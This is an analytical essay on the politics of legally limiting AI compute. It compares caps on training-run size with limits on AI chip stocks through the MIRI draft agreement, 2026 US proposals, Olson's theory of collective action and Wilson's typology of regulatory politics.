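# Concentrated and diffuse costs in the politics of AI compute limits

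## Two ways to limit AI computing power

Governments could pass laws limiting the computing power used to build artificial intelligence in two main ways. They could cap the size of a single training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model, or limit the number of specialised chips that do the calculating. A cap on training runs would first affect the handful of companies that train the most capable models. A limit on chips would also affect the firms that make them, the cloud companies that rent them out, and the businesses, researchers and governments that use them. Political scientists and economists have argued since the 1960s that how a policy distributes its costs affects its chances of passing and lasting.

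### Compute and why regulators look at it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model's output improves, and every adjustment takes simple arithmetic. Each step of that arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number used in training measures the size of the run. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10²⁵ is ten times as much. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) distinguish FLOP, a total, from FLOPS, the number of operations per second.

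AI chips are processors built to do huge numbers of these operations at the same time. Their computing capacity is usually measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 990 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The size of a run is the number of chips, times their top speed, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice, times the seconds they run. Ten thousand H100s working at half their top speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days.

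Companies house these chips in data centres, buildings that hold and power large computer systems. The largest data centre of 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts, according to Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), an advocacy article. Some now draw up to 2 gigawatts, enough for 1.6 million homes.

Regulators like to target compute partly because they can measure it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that training compute correlates with what a model can do, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. Hardware is also easier to control than software, which anyone can copy, because it comes through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors.

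Still, compute is a proxy for what regulators care about. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it, and on past trends the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. After two years, a cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore permit a model as capable as one that needed about nine times as much compute when the cap was set. For such reasons, the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. The exact number matters much more for a ban, because a developer who reaches it has to stop, while one who crosses a filter by mistake only has extra paperwork.

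### What each limit forbids

A run cap is a legal ceiling on the FLOP used to train any one AI model. It applies to whoever trains the model, so a high ceiling constrains only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Under a run cap alone, a developer may own as many chips as it can afford and run its finished models for customers without limit.

An inspector enforcing a run cap calculates the total number of operations from how many chips worked on the model, how fast they ran and for how long. The inspector also has to decide which stages of training count as part of the run. Developers first train a model on broad data (pre-training) and then train it further for particular skills or behaviour (post-training). If the cap covered only pre-training, developers would have an incentive to move work into post-training.

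A chip stock limit is a legal ceiling on how many AI chips anyone may make, sell or hold. Inspectors count the chips in H100-equivalents, so that nobody can evade the limit by buying fewer, faster ones. A chip counts toward the limit whether it is used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

Lawmakers could limit AI computing power by restricting either the production or the possession of chips. Under a production limit, manufacturers may make only a set number of new chips each year, and an inspector checks what leaves the plant. Present owners keep their chips, but chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the limit eventually fixes the total stock. If chips lasted four years and factories could make one million a year, the stock would settle at four million, whatever its starting size. A possession limit applies directly to owners and requires a register of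 who holds which chips and where. As soon as it takes effect, some owners may have to give up or switch off hardware they have already paid for.

A limit on cluster size restricts how many chips an operator may connect or keep together at one site. Proposals often bundle it with other limits, but it differs from them because the total number of chips can keep growing as long as they stay in small, separate groups. Inspectors have to check buildings and network cables as well as count chips.

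Neither a run cap nor a chip stock limit can replace the other. If a government froze the stock of chips but set no rule on their use, a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a size that already exists, could still complete a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at half speed. Under a run cap alone, the stock of chips would keep growing, so someone who decided to break the rule could finish a forbidden run faster.

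### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed worked example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It contains fifteen articles with specific figures. An earlier draft by other campaigners, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, on which Andrea Miotti worked, had as its main provision a ban on AI development above a set amount of compute. The MIRI agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues believe such AI could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would run it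 day to day.

The draft is primarily a run cap. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, the latter mainly to prevent substantial upgrades to existing models. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would have to report the run in advance, with its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission. The technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

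These ceilings are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. They chose a figure below current practice because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same number of FLOP. They would rather limit what models can do, but no one can predict that with confidence before training. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made its signatories scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a ceiling below existing levels.

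The draft relies on counting chips to check compliance with the cap. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their location, type and quantity, then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would stay in the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

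The figure of 16 follows from the FLOP thresholds. By the paper's estimate, 16 H100s running at half speed in a faster 8-bit format would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with fewer chips could still reach the monitored range, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. This design would therefore forbid only very large training runs but also impose duties on laboratories whose runs are far smaller. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

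The draft is more permissive about the total number of chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Sales to countries outside the agreement would normally be refused. The governing council, at first just the United States and China, could also choose to impose a chip stock limit by capping annual production at a level high enough to replace ageing chips and allow "modest expansion".

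A harsher fallback, suggested in the notes to the related treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It, is to end all production of new AI chips if monitoring factories and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Fewer chips could then be diverted, but the world would also lose the use of those chips for purposes unrelated to developing AI. Inspectors would still have to check that the factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chip.

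Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In their view, neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development, and they propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who set out a similar system of FLOP caps and production quotas, do not assume that the will exists either. MIRI answers that many policies lack support until they suddenly gain it, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. That is historically true, but it is hard to tell these policies beforehand from those that never gain support. The answer also does not establish which kind of limit governments would choose once they wanted one.

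### What is in force

As of early December 2026, no government enforces a run cap or has set a general ceiling on the stock of AI chips. Some laws impose duties on developers of models above a FLOP threshold but leave them free to train those models. American export controls restrict who abroad may buy AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set quotas for many countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply.

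The boldest proposal in the US Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that it would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, defines superintelligence by what a system can do rather than by FLOP. Del Schlangen criticizes this approach in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), pointing out that the bill lists the ability to automate AI research among its forbidden traits and that its sponsors have described today's models as having it. Whether moderate Democrats will support the bill is uncertain, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would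 Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026).

Other plans in Washington also do not address FLOP or chips. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have a draft that would let the government do so. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, but Trump also wants more data centres quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

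The developers are not asking for a compute limit either. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In September he had suggested limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable, but he now prefers to block models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), by the technology commentator Michael Parekh, traces this change and adds that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, while a threshold based on ability would not. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests regulating how companies divide their compute, for instance by requiring them to use at least 70 percent of it to serve outside customers. That would slow research without capping the size of a training run or the number of chips.

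No compute limit is in force, so evidence about whether one would succeed has to come from theory, from AI rules that resemble one of the two limits, and from older regulation with a similar distribution of costs.

### Passing a limit and keeping it

A compute limit has to be durable as well as enacted. Enactment is the passage of a rule into law, and durability is whether the rule keeps its force afterwards, without repeal, dilution or neglect. A limit can be enacted within a few weeks of public alarm, but its durability depends on what legislators, officials and companies do in the years that follow, when the alarm may have faded but the costs remain.

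Scher and colleagues expect that the halt in the MIRI draft might have to last for decades, yet a country could leave on 12 months' notice, and the parties would review the agreement every three years. The cap could also weaken without being repealed, because officials would have to keep lowering the thresholds as training methods improve. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. A company that had failed to stop the original agreement would then need to persuade only one of those two governments to leave the thresholds unchanged.

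A run cap with a high ceiling gives a few very rich companies a motive to oppose it. A chip stock limit gives a smaller motive to far more people, most of whom have never thought about compute. Does concentrating the costs on a few parties make a limit easier or harder for legislators to pass, and easier or harder to keep in place afterward?

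## Olson's theory: why small groups organise and large groups often do not

A company that dislikes a proposed law can pay to fight it or hope that somebody else will. The standard theory of this choice comes from *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the American economist Mancur Olson (1965). Olson argued that small groups often organise to pursue a shared interest but large groups usually do not, even if every member wants the same thing and agrees on how to get it. He rejected the belief, then common among political scientists, that people who share an interest will normally organise to pursue it.

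### The argument step by step

Olson started from the collective good, which is anything, such as national defence, that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. Any shared aim becomes a collective good when someone achieves it, including a change in government policy. If a legislature drops a chip stock limit, every company that would have borne the cost avoids it, whether or not that company paid for the lobbying.

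Each member then compares its own gain with its own cost. In a group of thousands, one contribution barely affects the outcome, and a member who gives nothing still benefits if the others win. A member who reasons this way keeps its money and free rides. The others face the same choice, so the group spends far less on its common aim than would suit its members, and often spends nothing.

Olson compared this with a market of many small farmers. They would earn more if they all grew less and the price rose, but no single farmer can move the price, so each grows as much as is profitable. They would also gain from a government price support, but none has a reason to fund the campaign for it, because one farmer's money would make no visible difference.

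Olson argued that members of a large organisation have little reason to fear that others will drop out if they do, because nobody notices the loss of one person's dues or reacts to it. Loyalty is not enough to make people contribute either. Citizens may love their country and depend on its courts and police, but no major modern state has been able to rely on voluntary donations instead of taxes.

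The argument also applies to unselfish people. Someone who cared only about other farmers would still do better to give money where it had a noticeable effect. Olson compared a sacrifice for a very large group to fighting a flood with a pail.

### When one member will pay for everyone

Olson also stated a condition under which a member will supply the collective good alone. Call the gain to the whole group Vg, the gain to one member Vi, and the cost of obtaining the good C. The member's share of the group's gain is F = Vi/Vg. Paying the whole cost is worthwhile for that member if Vi is greater than C. Since Vi equals F times Vg, this is the same as:

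F > C/Vg

If a campaign costs a twentieth of what it is worth to the group, any member who would receive more than a twentieth of the benefit has reason to pay for the whole campaign.

In an invented example, a proposed compute limit would cost the parties it burdens $40 billion in total, and a $200 million campaign would cut its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. On average the campaign would save them a tenth of $40 billion, so Vg is $4 billion and C/Vg is 5 percent.

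Suppose first that one developer would bear 40 percent of the cost. It stands to lose $16 billion, and the campaign is worth $1.6 billion to it. The developer would pay the $200 million even if nobody else gave anything.

If the same $40 billion is spread equally over 2 million firms, each stands to lose $20,000. The campaign is then worth $2,000 to each firm, so none will spend $200 million on it alone. Together they could fund it for $100 apiece, a twentyfold return. But each firm's $100 pays for only one two-millionth of the campaign. If the campaign's effect is proportional to its budget, that contribution is worth a tenth of a cent to the firm that makes it.

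In the final case, five cloud companies bear half the cost in equal parts and 2 million small firms bear the rest. Each cloud company would lose $4 billion from the limits and gain $400 million from the campaign, so each has reason to pay for the campaign alone. The average loss per firm is about $20,000, almost the same as when the cost fell equally on 2 million firms. The difference is the size of the largest single stake, which determines whether any firm pays for the campaign. The small firms contribute nothing and receive half the benefit, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

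Whether a developer pays for a campaign also depends on how effective the campaign would be. If spending $200 million cut the chance of passage by only one percentage point, the developer with 40 percent of the cost would have an expected gain of $160 million, which is less than the campaign's price, so it would not pay.

A run cap with a high ceiling resembles the case of the single large developer, so Olson's theory gives good reason to expect well-funded opposition. A chip stock limit burdens many more parties, but it avoids such opposition only if none of them has a very large stake. If a few companies own a large share of the chips, they have reason to fight the limit even though their efforts would also benefit the other owners. A cost spread across many parties can therefore meet the same kind of resistance as a concentrated one.

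### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain enough to pay for the collective good alone. A group that includes the five cloud companies is privileged. It will probably act, though each of the five would prefer one of the others to pay, and all five might wait. Olson doubted that members would keep waiting indefinitely. But a campaign against a bill has a deadline, so even a short delay could leave too little time.

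In an intermediate group, no member would pay for the campaign alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice when one of them stops contributing. Suppose forty equal companies would share the $40 billion cost. The campaign is then worth $100 million to each, half of what it costs. Any three could fund it together and come out ahead, but each would rather be one of the 37 that do not pay. Olson thought the outcome depended on bargaining and that theory could not predict it.

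A latent group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else. The 2 million equal firms are a latent group. So are the people a compute limit is supposed to protect, because any safety it brings would also reach people who never campaigned for the limit. Olson observed that the multitudes with an interest in peace have no lobby to match those of the groups that may profit from war.

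Even a privileged group will usually spend less than would be best for its members as a whole. Each member stops paying once another dollar would bring that member less than a dollar in return, though the same dollar may bring the group much more. Suppose a second $200 million would cut the limit's chance of passing by another three percentage points. This would be worth $1.2 billion to all the payers together but only $120 million to each of the five cloud companies, so none would pay for it alone. A developer with 40 percent of the cost would gain $480 million, so it would pay. The concentration of costs therefore affects how much a group spends on opposing a limit, as well as whether it opposes the limit at all.

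Large groups also cost more to organise. Before they can lobby, somebody has to find the members, negotiate how much each will pay and staff an office. A few large companies may be able to coordinate by phone without setting up an organisation.

### How large groups get lobbies anyway

Doctors, farmers and union members all had powerful lobbies when Olson was writing, even though each group was very large. Olson attributed this to selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A union may have an agreement that an employer will hire only its members. The American Medical Association offered members journals and help against malpractice suits, which could give even a doctor who cared nothing for its politics good reason to join.

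Lobbying by such an organisation is a by-product of its other work. Olson's most detailed case was the Farm Bureau, an organisation of American farmers. In Illinois it controlled insurance companies and farm cooperatives that reserved many of their benefits for its members, and those benefits could be worth far more than the dues. Other states copied the arrangement, and national membership rose from 163,000 in 1933 to 1,275,000 in 1947. Olson found little sign that farmers joined for the lobbying, and the organisation seemed to have grown very quickly when its policies were least popular.

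By-product lobbying is an important exception in the case of a chip stock limit. Many ordinary businesses already belong to a chamber of commerce or a trade association, often for reasons unrelated to legislation. They do not have to build a lobby because they are already organised. No firm would send $100 to a new campaign, but its annual dues may already include that much for lobbying.

An existing organisation must still decide to spend money on this issue, and its members may disagree. Olson regarded particular industries as politically strong but business as a whole as a latent group. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for a much wider group, received about half its money from about 5 percent of its members. It could spend millions of dollars a year on politics, yet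 business as a whole failed to stop the growth of social welfare laws and progressive taxes. Olson argued that a small industry is often the only organised force on a question that concerns it alone, but faces other large organisations on national questions.

A chip stock limit could therefore bring in more business organisations and more groups that oppose business. A run cap might remain a technical matter that only the frontier developers follow closely, which would favour them. If it became a major public issue, they would lose some of that advantage.

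### Whether size itself matters

Olson summed up the argument by saying that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. Later researchers have found good reasons to doubt this as a general rule.

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups competing for a prize through lobbying. If a member's cost rises at least as fast as the square of its effort, larger groups are more effective, even when members have to divide the prize among themselves. For example, if a member's cost in dollars is the square of its units of effort, a hundred members making one unit each would spend $100 in total, while one member making all hundred units would spend $10,000. When costs rise more slowly than the square of effort, larger groups can still be more effective if enough of the prize benefits every member without being divided.

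How much this weakens Olson's argument depends on the kind of lobbying. It applies well to letters and phone calls to legislators, because a first call takes a few minutes and nobody has time to make thousands. Paid campaigns are a weaker case, since a rich company can hire a second lobbyist for about the price of the first. Olson also accepted that people will take on very small burdens without thinking much about them, so union members who would not pay dues voluntarily might still vote for a rule that made everyone pay. The owners of 2 million firms could likewise influence an election even if they never funded a lobby.

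The effect of group size can also depend on how the cost of the collective good changes with the number of people who share it. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell agree with Olson when the cost rises with that number. When the cost hardly changes, they expect larger groups to act more often, because such groups have more resources and are more likely to contain a critical mass, a few members with both a strong interest and the means to act. A campaign against a law is closer to the second case, because the advertising costs the same whether the law burdens five companies or 2 million.

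Olson's best reply is that his condition already allows for this, so the objection weakens the slogan much more than the condition. He wrote that a group with unequal stakes is more likely to act than an otherwise identical group with equal ones. Adding 2 million small firms to the five cloud companies does not reduce what the five would lose, so it gives them no reason to stop paying. Size makes action less likely when it divides a fixed cost into smaller stakes, as when 2 million equal firms replace one large developer.

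Experiments also raise doubt about whether people free ride as much as Olson supposed. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory tests with groups of up to 100 people, in which large groups provided a collective good much as small ones did, even though one person's contribution made almost no difference. This is evidence against the claim that people never contribute when their effect is negligible. But the experimenter had already gathered the group and asked everyone to take part, so the participants did not have to organise themselves. A group of 100 people is also far smaller than one of 2 million firms, and firms have managers who must justify what they spend.

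Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Group Size and Collective Action* examined 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that organised the monitoring of their community forests. Medium-sized villages did better than small or large ones. Olson could answer that a very small village may lack the people or money that getting started often requires. That would explain the result, but it concedes that smaller groups are not always better at organising.

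Gary Becker, another economist, was more optimistic about lobbying. Knowledge Problem's *People are People* recounts his 1983 argument that competition between pressure groups would drive out inefficient policies. If so, a very wasteful compute limit should provoke enough opposition to defeat it, however many people shared the cost. The article objects that Becker neglected how some groups can organise more easily than others. American sugar producers have had tariff protection since 1789, and three large family-owned firms now lead the industry. Consumers pay for the tariff through higher prices, but each loses so little that hardly anyone notices. Sugar is only one case, but it is hard to reconcile with Becker's argument.

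### Environmental groups that lasted

The hardest cases for Olson's theory are large groups that have kept up a lobby for decades without a trade or profession to hold them together. R. Shep Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998) described American environmental groups as "Olson-defying organizations". People benefit from clean air whether or not they helped campaign for it, so on Olson's theory hardly anyone should pay to support the campaign. Yet between 1980 and about 1990 the Sierra Club grew from 180,000 members to more than 550,000, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which brings lawsuits over pollution, grew from 42,000 to 125,000.

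Part of their success fits the theory. Some groups attracted members with selective incentives such as calendars, recreation guides and discounts. Large foundations paid for the early work of others, much as a single large member pays in a privileged group. Environmental laws also let groups collect legal fees, and some used the money from one case to pay for the next. Melnick nevertheless thinks that in the long run the groups depended on people who gave small sums and staff who worked for low pay because they believed in the cause.

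Olson considered moral motives such as guilt, which can work as a selective incentive because a person who feels guilty about not contributing can escape the guilt only by contributing. But he declined to use such motives to explain any actual group, because nobody can observe a motive directly and the theory might then become impossible to test. He also admitted that his theory offered little insight into philanthropic lobbies. That limitation is serious here, since many campaigners for compute limits say they are trying to prevent human extinction.

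A better defence of Olson compares members with supporters. In 1990 and 1991 about 60 percent of Americans thought there was too little environmental regulation, but only about one American in 450 belonged to the Sierra Club. Nearly everyone who agreed with the club was free riding. Olson was right that a large group provides much less support than one would expect from its size, but he assumed too quickly that this support would be politically insignificant.

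According to Melnick, so small a fraction could have so much influence because environmental groups could threaten to draw the attention of millions of otherwise inactive voters to a legislator's record. They labelled the members of Congress with the worst environmental records the "Dirty Dozen", following the example of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Nader never organised most consumers, but he publicised which votes in Congress were against their interests, and journalists and rival candidates did much of the work of spreading this information.

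The companies on the other side had collective action problems too. Melnick notes that trade associations often fail to agree on controversial questions, partly because the same regulation can hurt one firm more than its competitor. Frontier developers may each have enough at stake to lobby alone but still disagree about what the law should say.

In an appendix added in 1971, Olson accepted that politicians looking for votes may propose measures for people who have no lobby. But he thought organisation still mattered a good deal, and pointed to the many laws that favour special interests. A legislator could nonetheless take up a compute limit on behalf of an unorganised public. The chance of success would depend on both who benefits from the limit and who bears its costs, which James Q. Wilson's typology of regulatory politics considers together.

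## Wilson's four kinds of regulatory politics

Olson's theory deals with one group at a time. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson compared the people who would pay for a policy with the people who would gain from it, and argued that each combination leads to its own kind of politics. He set out the idea at the end of *Political Organizations* (1973) and developed it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection of agency studies that he edited. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test economic theories that he thought were misguided, chiefly the theory of capture.

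### The theory Wilson was answering

An industry has captured a regulatory agency when the agency acts in the industry's interest instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler gave this idea its most influential form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them.

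Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler treated regulation as a product for sale. In his account, firms offer campaign money, jobs for party members and help turning out voters. In return they want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back rival products, or fixed prices. They usually prefer a barrier to a subsidy, because newcomers could claim part of the subsidy. The voters who bear the cost have little reason to find out about it.

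Stigler's evidence was thin. In the 1930s American states limited the size and weight of trucks, and he found stricter limits where railroads had shorter freight routes and so competed more directly with trucks. This pattern is consistent with railroads using the law against their rivals. But sparsely populated states probably had both longer rail routes and less to fear from heavy trucks, so legislators who cared only about safety might have written the same rules. The theory ran into bigger problems within a few years, when Congress deregulated airlines and trucking, which Stigler had not foreseen, and passed environmental and consumer laws that industry had fought.

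Wilson thought that capture happens under particular conditions, and he compared a single explanation of regulation to a single explanation of disease, according to DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982). He also doubted that only businesses would try to capture agencies. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he wrote that if airlines want to capture their regulator, then professors presumably want to capture the National Science Foundation. On Stigler's theory, a compute limit would pass mainly because some industry wanted it, while Wilson's typology also allows for a limit that the affected industry opposes.

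### Four combinations of costs and benefits

Wilson asked whether the costs of a policy fall on few parties or many, and whether its benefits do. The answers give four types.

| | Benefits spread over many | Benefits for a few |
|---|---|---|
| Costs spread over many | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| Costs on a few | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest-group politics |

Client politics comes closest to Stigler's account. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 to regulate American airlines, and for about four decades the board kept new airlines out and fares high. The airlines were few and well organised, while each passenger lost only a little on each ticket. Wilson expected such an industry to avoid publicity, since attention might lead the people paying to organise.

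In interest-group politics, two organised sides oppose each other. For example, labour unions want safer workplaces, and employers do not want to pay for them. Wilson expected such conflicts to produce something like a contract between the two sides. Neither side dominates permanently, so both keep trying to renegotiate the deal and often go to court.

In majoritarian politics, almost everyone bears the costs and almost everyone may benefit. Social Security, the American public pension, is a plausible example from 1935, when neither its supporters nor its opponents were well organised. Wilson said little about this type in his early work on business regulation because it involves no clash between distinct interests. In *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, Gustavsson (1980) compares majoritarian politics to insurance and sees little reason for conflict except over what government may legitimately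 do.

Stigler's theory is worst at explaining entrepreneurial politics, in which a few parties bear the cost of a policy that would help a large and unorganised public. In the 1960s, for example, Congress passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organised businesses. Wilson thought that legislators have much to gain from publicity in these cases. They tend to present the problem as an evil, preferably with a particular company to blame, and a compromise would take away the bill's moral appeal. The campaign may therefore shape the remedy as much as analysis of the problem does. A run cap passed this way could have a ceiling that sounded good in a speech but had little to do with the level of risk.

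### How reformers beat organised opponents

The political scientist Charles Cameron argues in *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, that a programme usually can't pass when only its opponents are organised. The exceptions tend to involve a shock, a policy entrepreneur, sympathetic journalists and a promise that somebody else will pay.

A scandal or disaster can draw public attention to a neglected problem. Train wrecks and bridge collapses, for instance, lead to demands for spending on safety. Cameron advises opponents to call for more study, because public attention fades quickly. A bill that isn't ready when the disaster happens may therefore come too late to benefit from that attention.

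A policy entrepreneur is someone who puts time and effort into winning support for a policy, often on behalf of people who have not organised. Representative Henry Waxman helped patients with rare diseases organise, and Congress then subsidised drugs that companies had thought too unprofitable to develop. Officials can also take this role. Education officials in the Obama administration, rather than a pressure group, proposed cutting off federal student loans to colleges whose students rarely graduated or found work, and the colleges fought the proposal.

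Rivalry between politicians can help too. Melnick argues that after 1969, when control of the American government was usually divided between the parties, each party wanted credit for popular environmental measures and feared blame for blocking them. President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in the next election, tried to outdo each other over the Clean Air Act of 1970.

Environmental campaigners also had friendly press coverage. In one survey, 69 percent of journalists said they would go to environmental activists for reliable information on the environment, and 27 percent named business. A lobbyist for the Natural Resources Defense Council told Melnick's conference that his side won when the media paid attention and lost when an issue was highly technical or settled in a back room. Supporters of a run cap could have trouble keeping media attention once the debate turns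 to the rules for counting FLOP, which are harder to explain on television than the ban itself.

The promise about who will pay matters most for comparing the two limits. Campaigners using the strategy Melnick calls "cost-externalization" promise benefits to a wide public and say that outsiders or very rich companies will bear most of the cost. They told Americans that the car industry would pay to remove smog and chemical companies would pay to clean up toxic waste. Politicians in New York and New England wanted to reduce acid rain in their own states by imposing costs on power companies in the Midwest.

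A run cap suits this strategy well. Its supporters could name a handful of rich companies and say, with some justification, that nobody else would have to change what they do. Supporters of a chip stock limit would find that harder to say to a university waiting for new chips. They could still blame the largest chip owners, but their opponents would have more sympathetic victims to show the public.

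Even with these advantages, reformers lose more often than they win. Melnick notes that Congress considered amendments to the Clean Air Act in nearly every session of the 1980s but did not pass them until 1990. Regulation can also weaken after a law passes. The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulatory laws come from brief bursts of public anger, and that once the anger fades, the agency has to fight without public support and gradually gives in to the companies it regulates.

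The reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew this argument, so they wrote detailed rules and strict deadlines into their laws and gave citizens the right to sue. Melnick thinks they largely succeeded, with help from sympathetic judges and congressional subcommittees. A law that created a run cap could likewise let outside groups sue an agency that failed to enforce it, though they would need evidence that companies keep secret about their training runs.

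### Where the two limits fit

A high cap on the size of training runs looks like entrepreneurial politics, because only a few parties would bear the costs of safety that everybody shared. A limit on the stock of chips is majoritarian politics if its costs are diffuse.

This classification assumes that the safety benefits are diffuse and partly in the future. Cameron observes that future victims of gun violence can't organise because they don't yet know who they are, and the same is true of people whom AI might harm in ten years. If a limit also brought scarcity rents to an identifiable industry, some of its benefits would be concentrated and its politics would change.

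The classification also assumes that people perceive their costs correctly. A business may never connect a rise in its cloud bill with a law on chips, and a small start-up may fight a cap on compute per training run that would never apply to it. In both cases, people would act on what they believe the policy costs them.

Asteroid defence is one of Cameron's examples of majoritarian politics. Few people oppose a programme to find and divert dangerous asteroids, but nobody has organised to support one either. He expects that to change overnight if an asteroid destroys a city, and he advises advocates to have a complete plan ready. The MIRI draft could serve as such a plan for AI. However, a chip stock limit would be harder to sustain than asteroid defence because it would deprive many people of something they wanted to use.

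Wilson also distinguished between adopting a new policy and amending an existing one. He thought a major new policy needs a change in public opinion that organised groups can rarely produce on their own. Once the policy exists, people soon stop arguing about whether government should act. Amendments then depend more on who would gain or lose from them.

A run cap could therefore be easier to weaken after it passes than a chip stock limit. A proposal to raise the cap would benefit a few developers and spread the added risk over everyone else. That is client politics, which Cameron considers the easiest setting for changing a law. If the costs of a chip stock limit were diffuse, a proposal to relax it would have no client, and it could fail simply because changing any American law is difficult. This favours the chip stock limit, unless a few companies would gain a great deal from being allowed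 more chips.

Gustavsson objects that Wilson classified changes in policy and so had little to say about policies that stay the same. A fixed ceiling on FLOP is such a policy, and it becomes less strict in effect as training methods improve. To keep it equally strict, its supporters would have to win another round of entrepreneurial politics each time they wanted to lower it.

### Why the categories can shift

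A policy's costs depend on the baseline they are measured against. Gustavsson's example is a proposal to cut a Swedish marginal tax rate from 65 to 60 percent for people in one income bracket. Compared with no income tax, even the lower rate takes money from a few people for the benefit of many, but Swedish politicians saw the cut as a gift to a few at the majority's expense. Similarly, a limit on the stock of chips set at today's level would take no chips from anyone, but it could be very expensive for a company that had planned to double its data centres.

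"Concentrated" is also ambiguous. It can mean that few people bear the costs, or that those who bear them are easy to tell apart from everyone else. Chip owners might be numerous and still easy to identify, particularly if the law required a register of them. A public register would also reduce a lobby's cost of finding members, one of the costs that Olson thought kept large groups from organising.

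Sometimes nobody knows who will bear a policy's costs or receive its benefits. DeLong calls this problem for Wilson's typology crucial and credits the legal scholar Peter Schuck with raising it. The problem is particularly serious for compute limits, because the cost of a chip stock limit depends on how useful future AI would have been, and its benefit on how dangerous that AI would have been. Experts disagree widely about both.

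Cameron's more basic objection is that Wilson treated the distribution of costs as the cause of the politics, when politicians also decide who bears the costs. They can exempt small firms, compensate chip owners or delay a rule for one industry. The distribution of costs in a finished law may therefore result from the lobbying it is supposed to explain. Cameron keeps Wilson's four names but sorts proposals by whether their supporters and opponents are organised.

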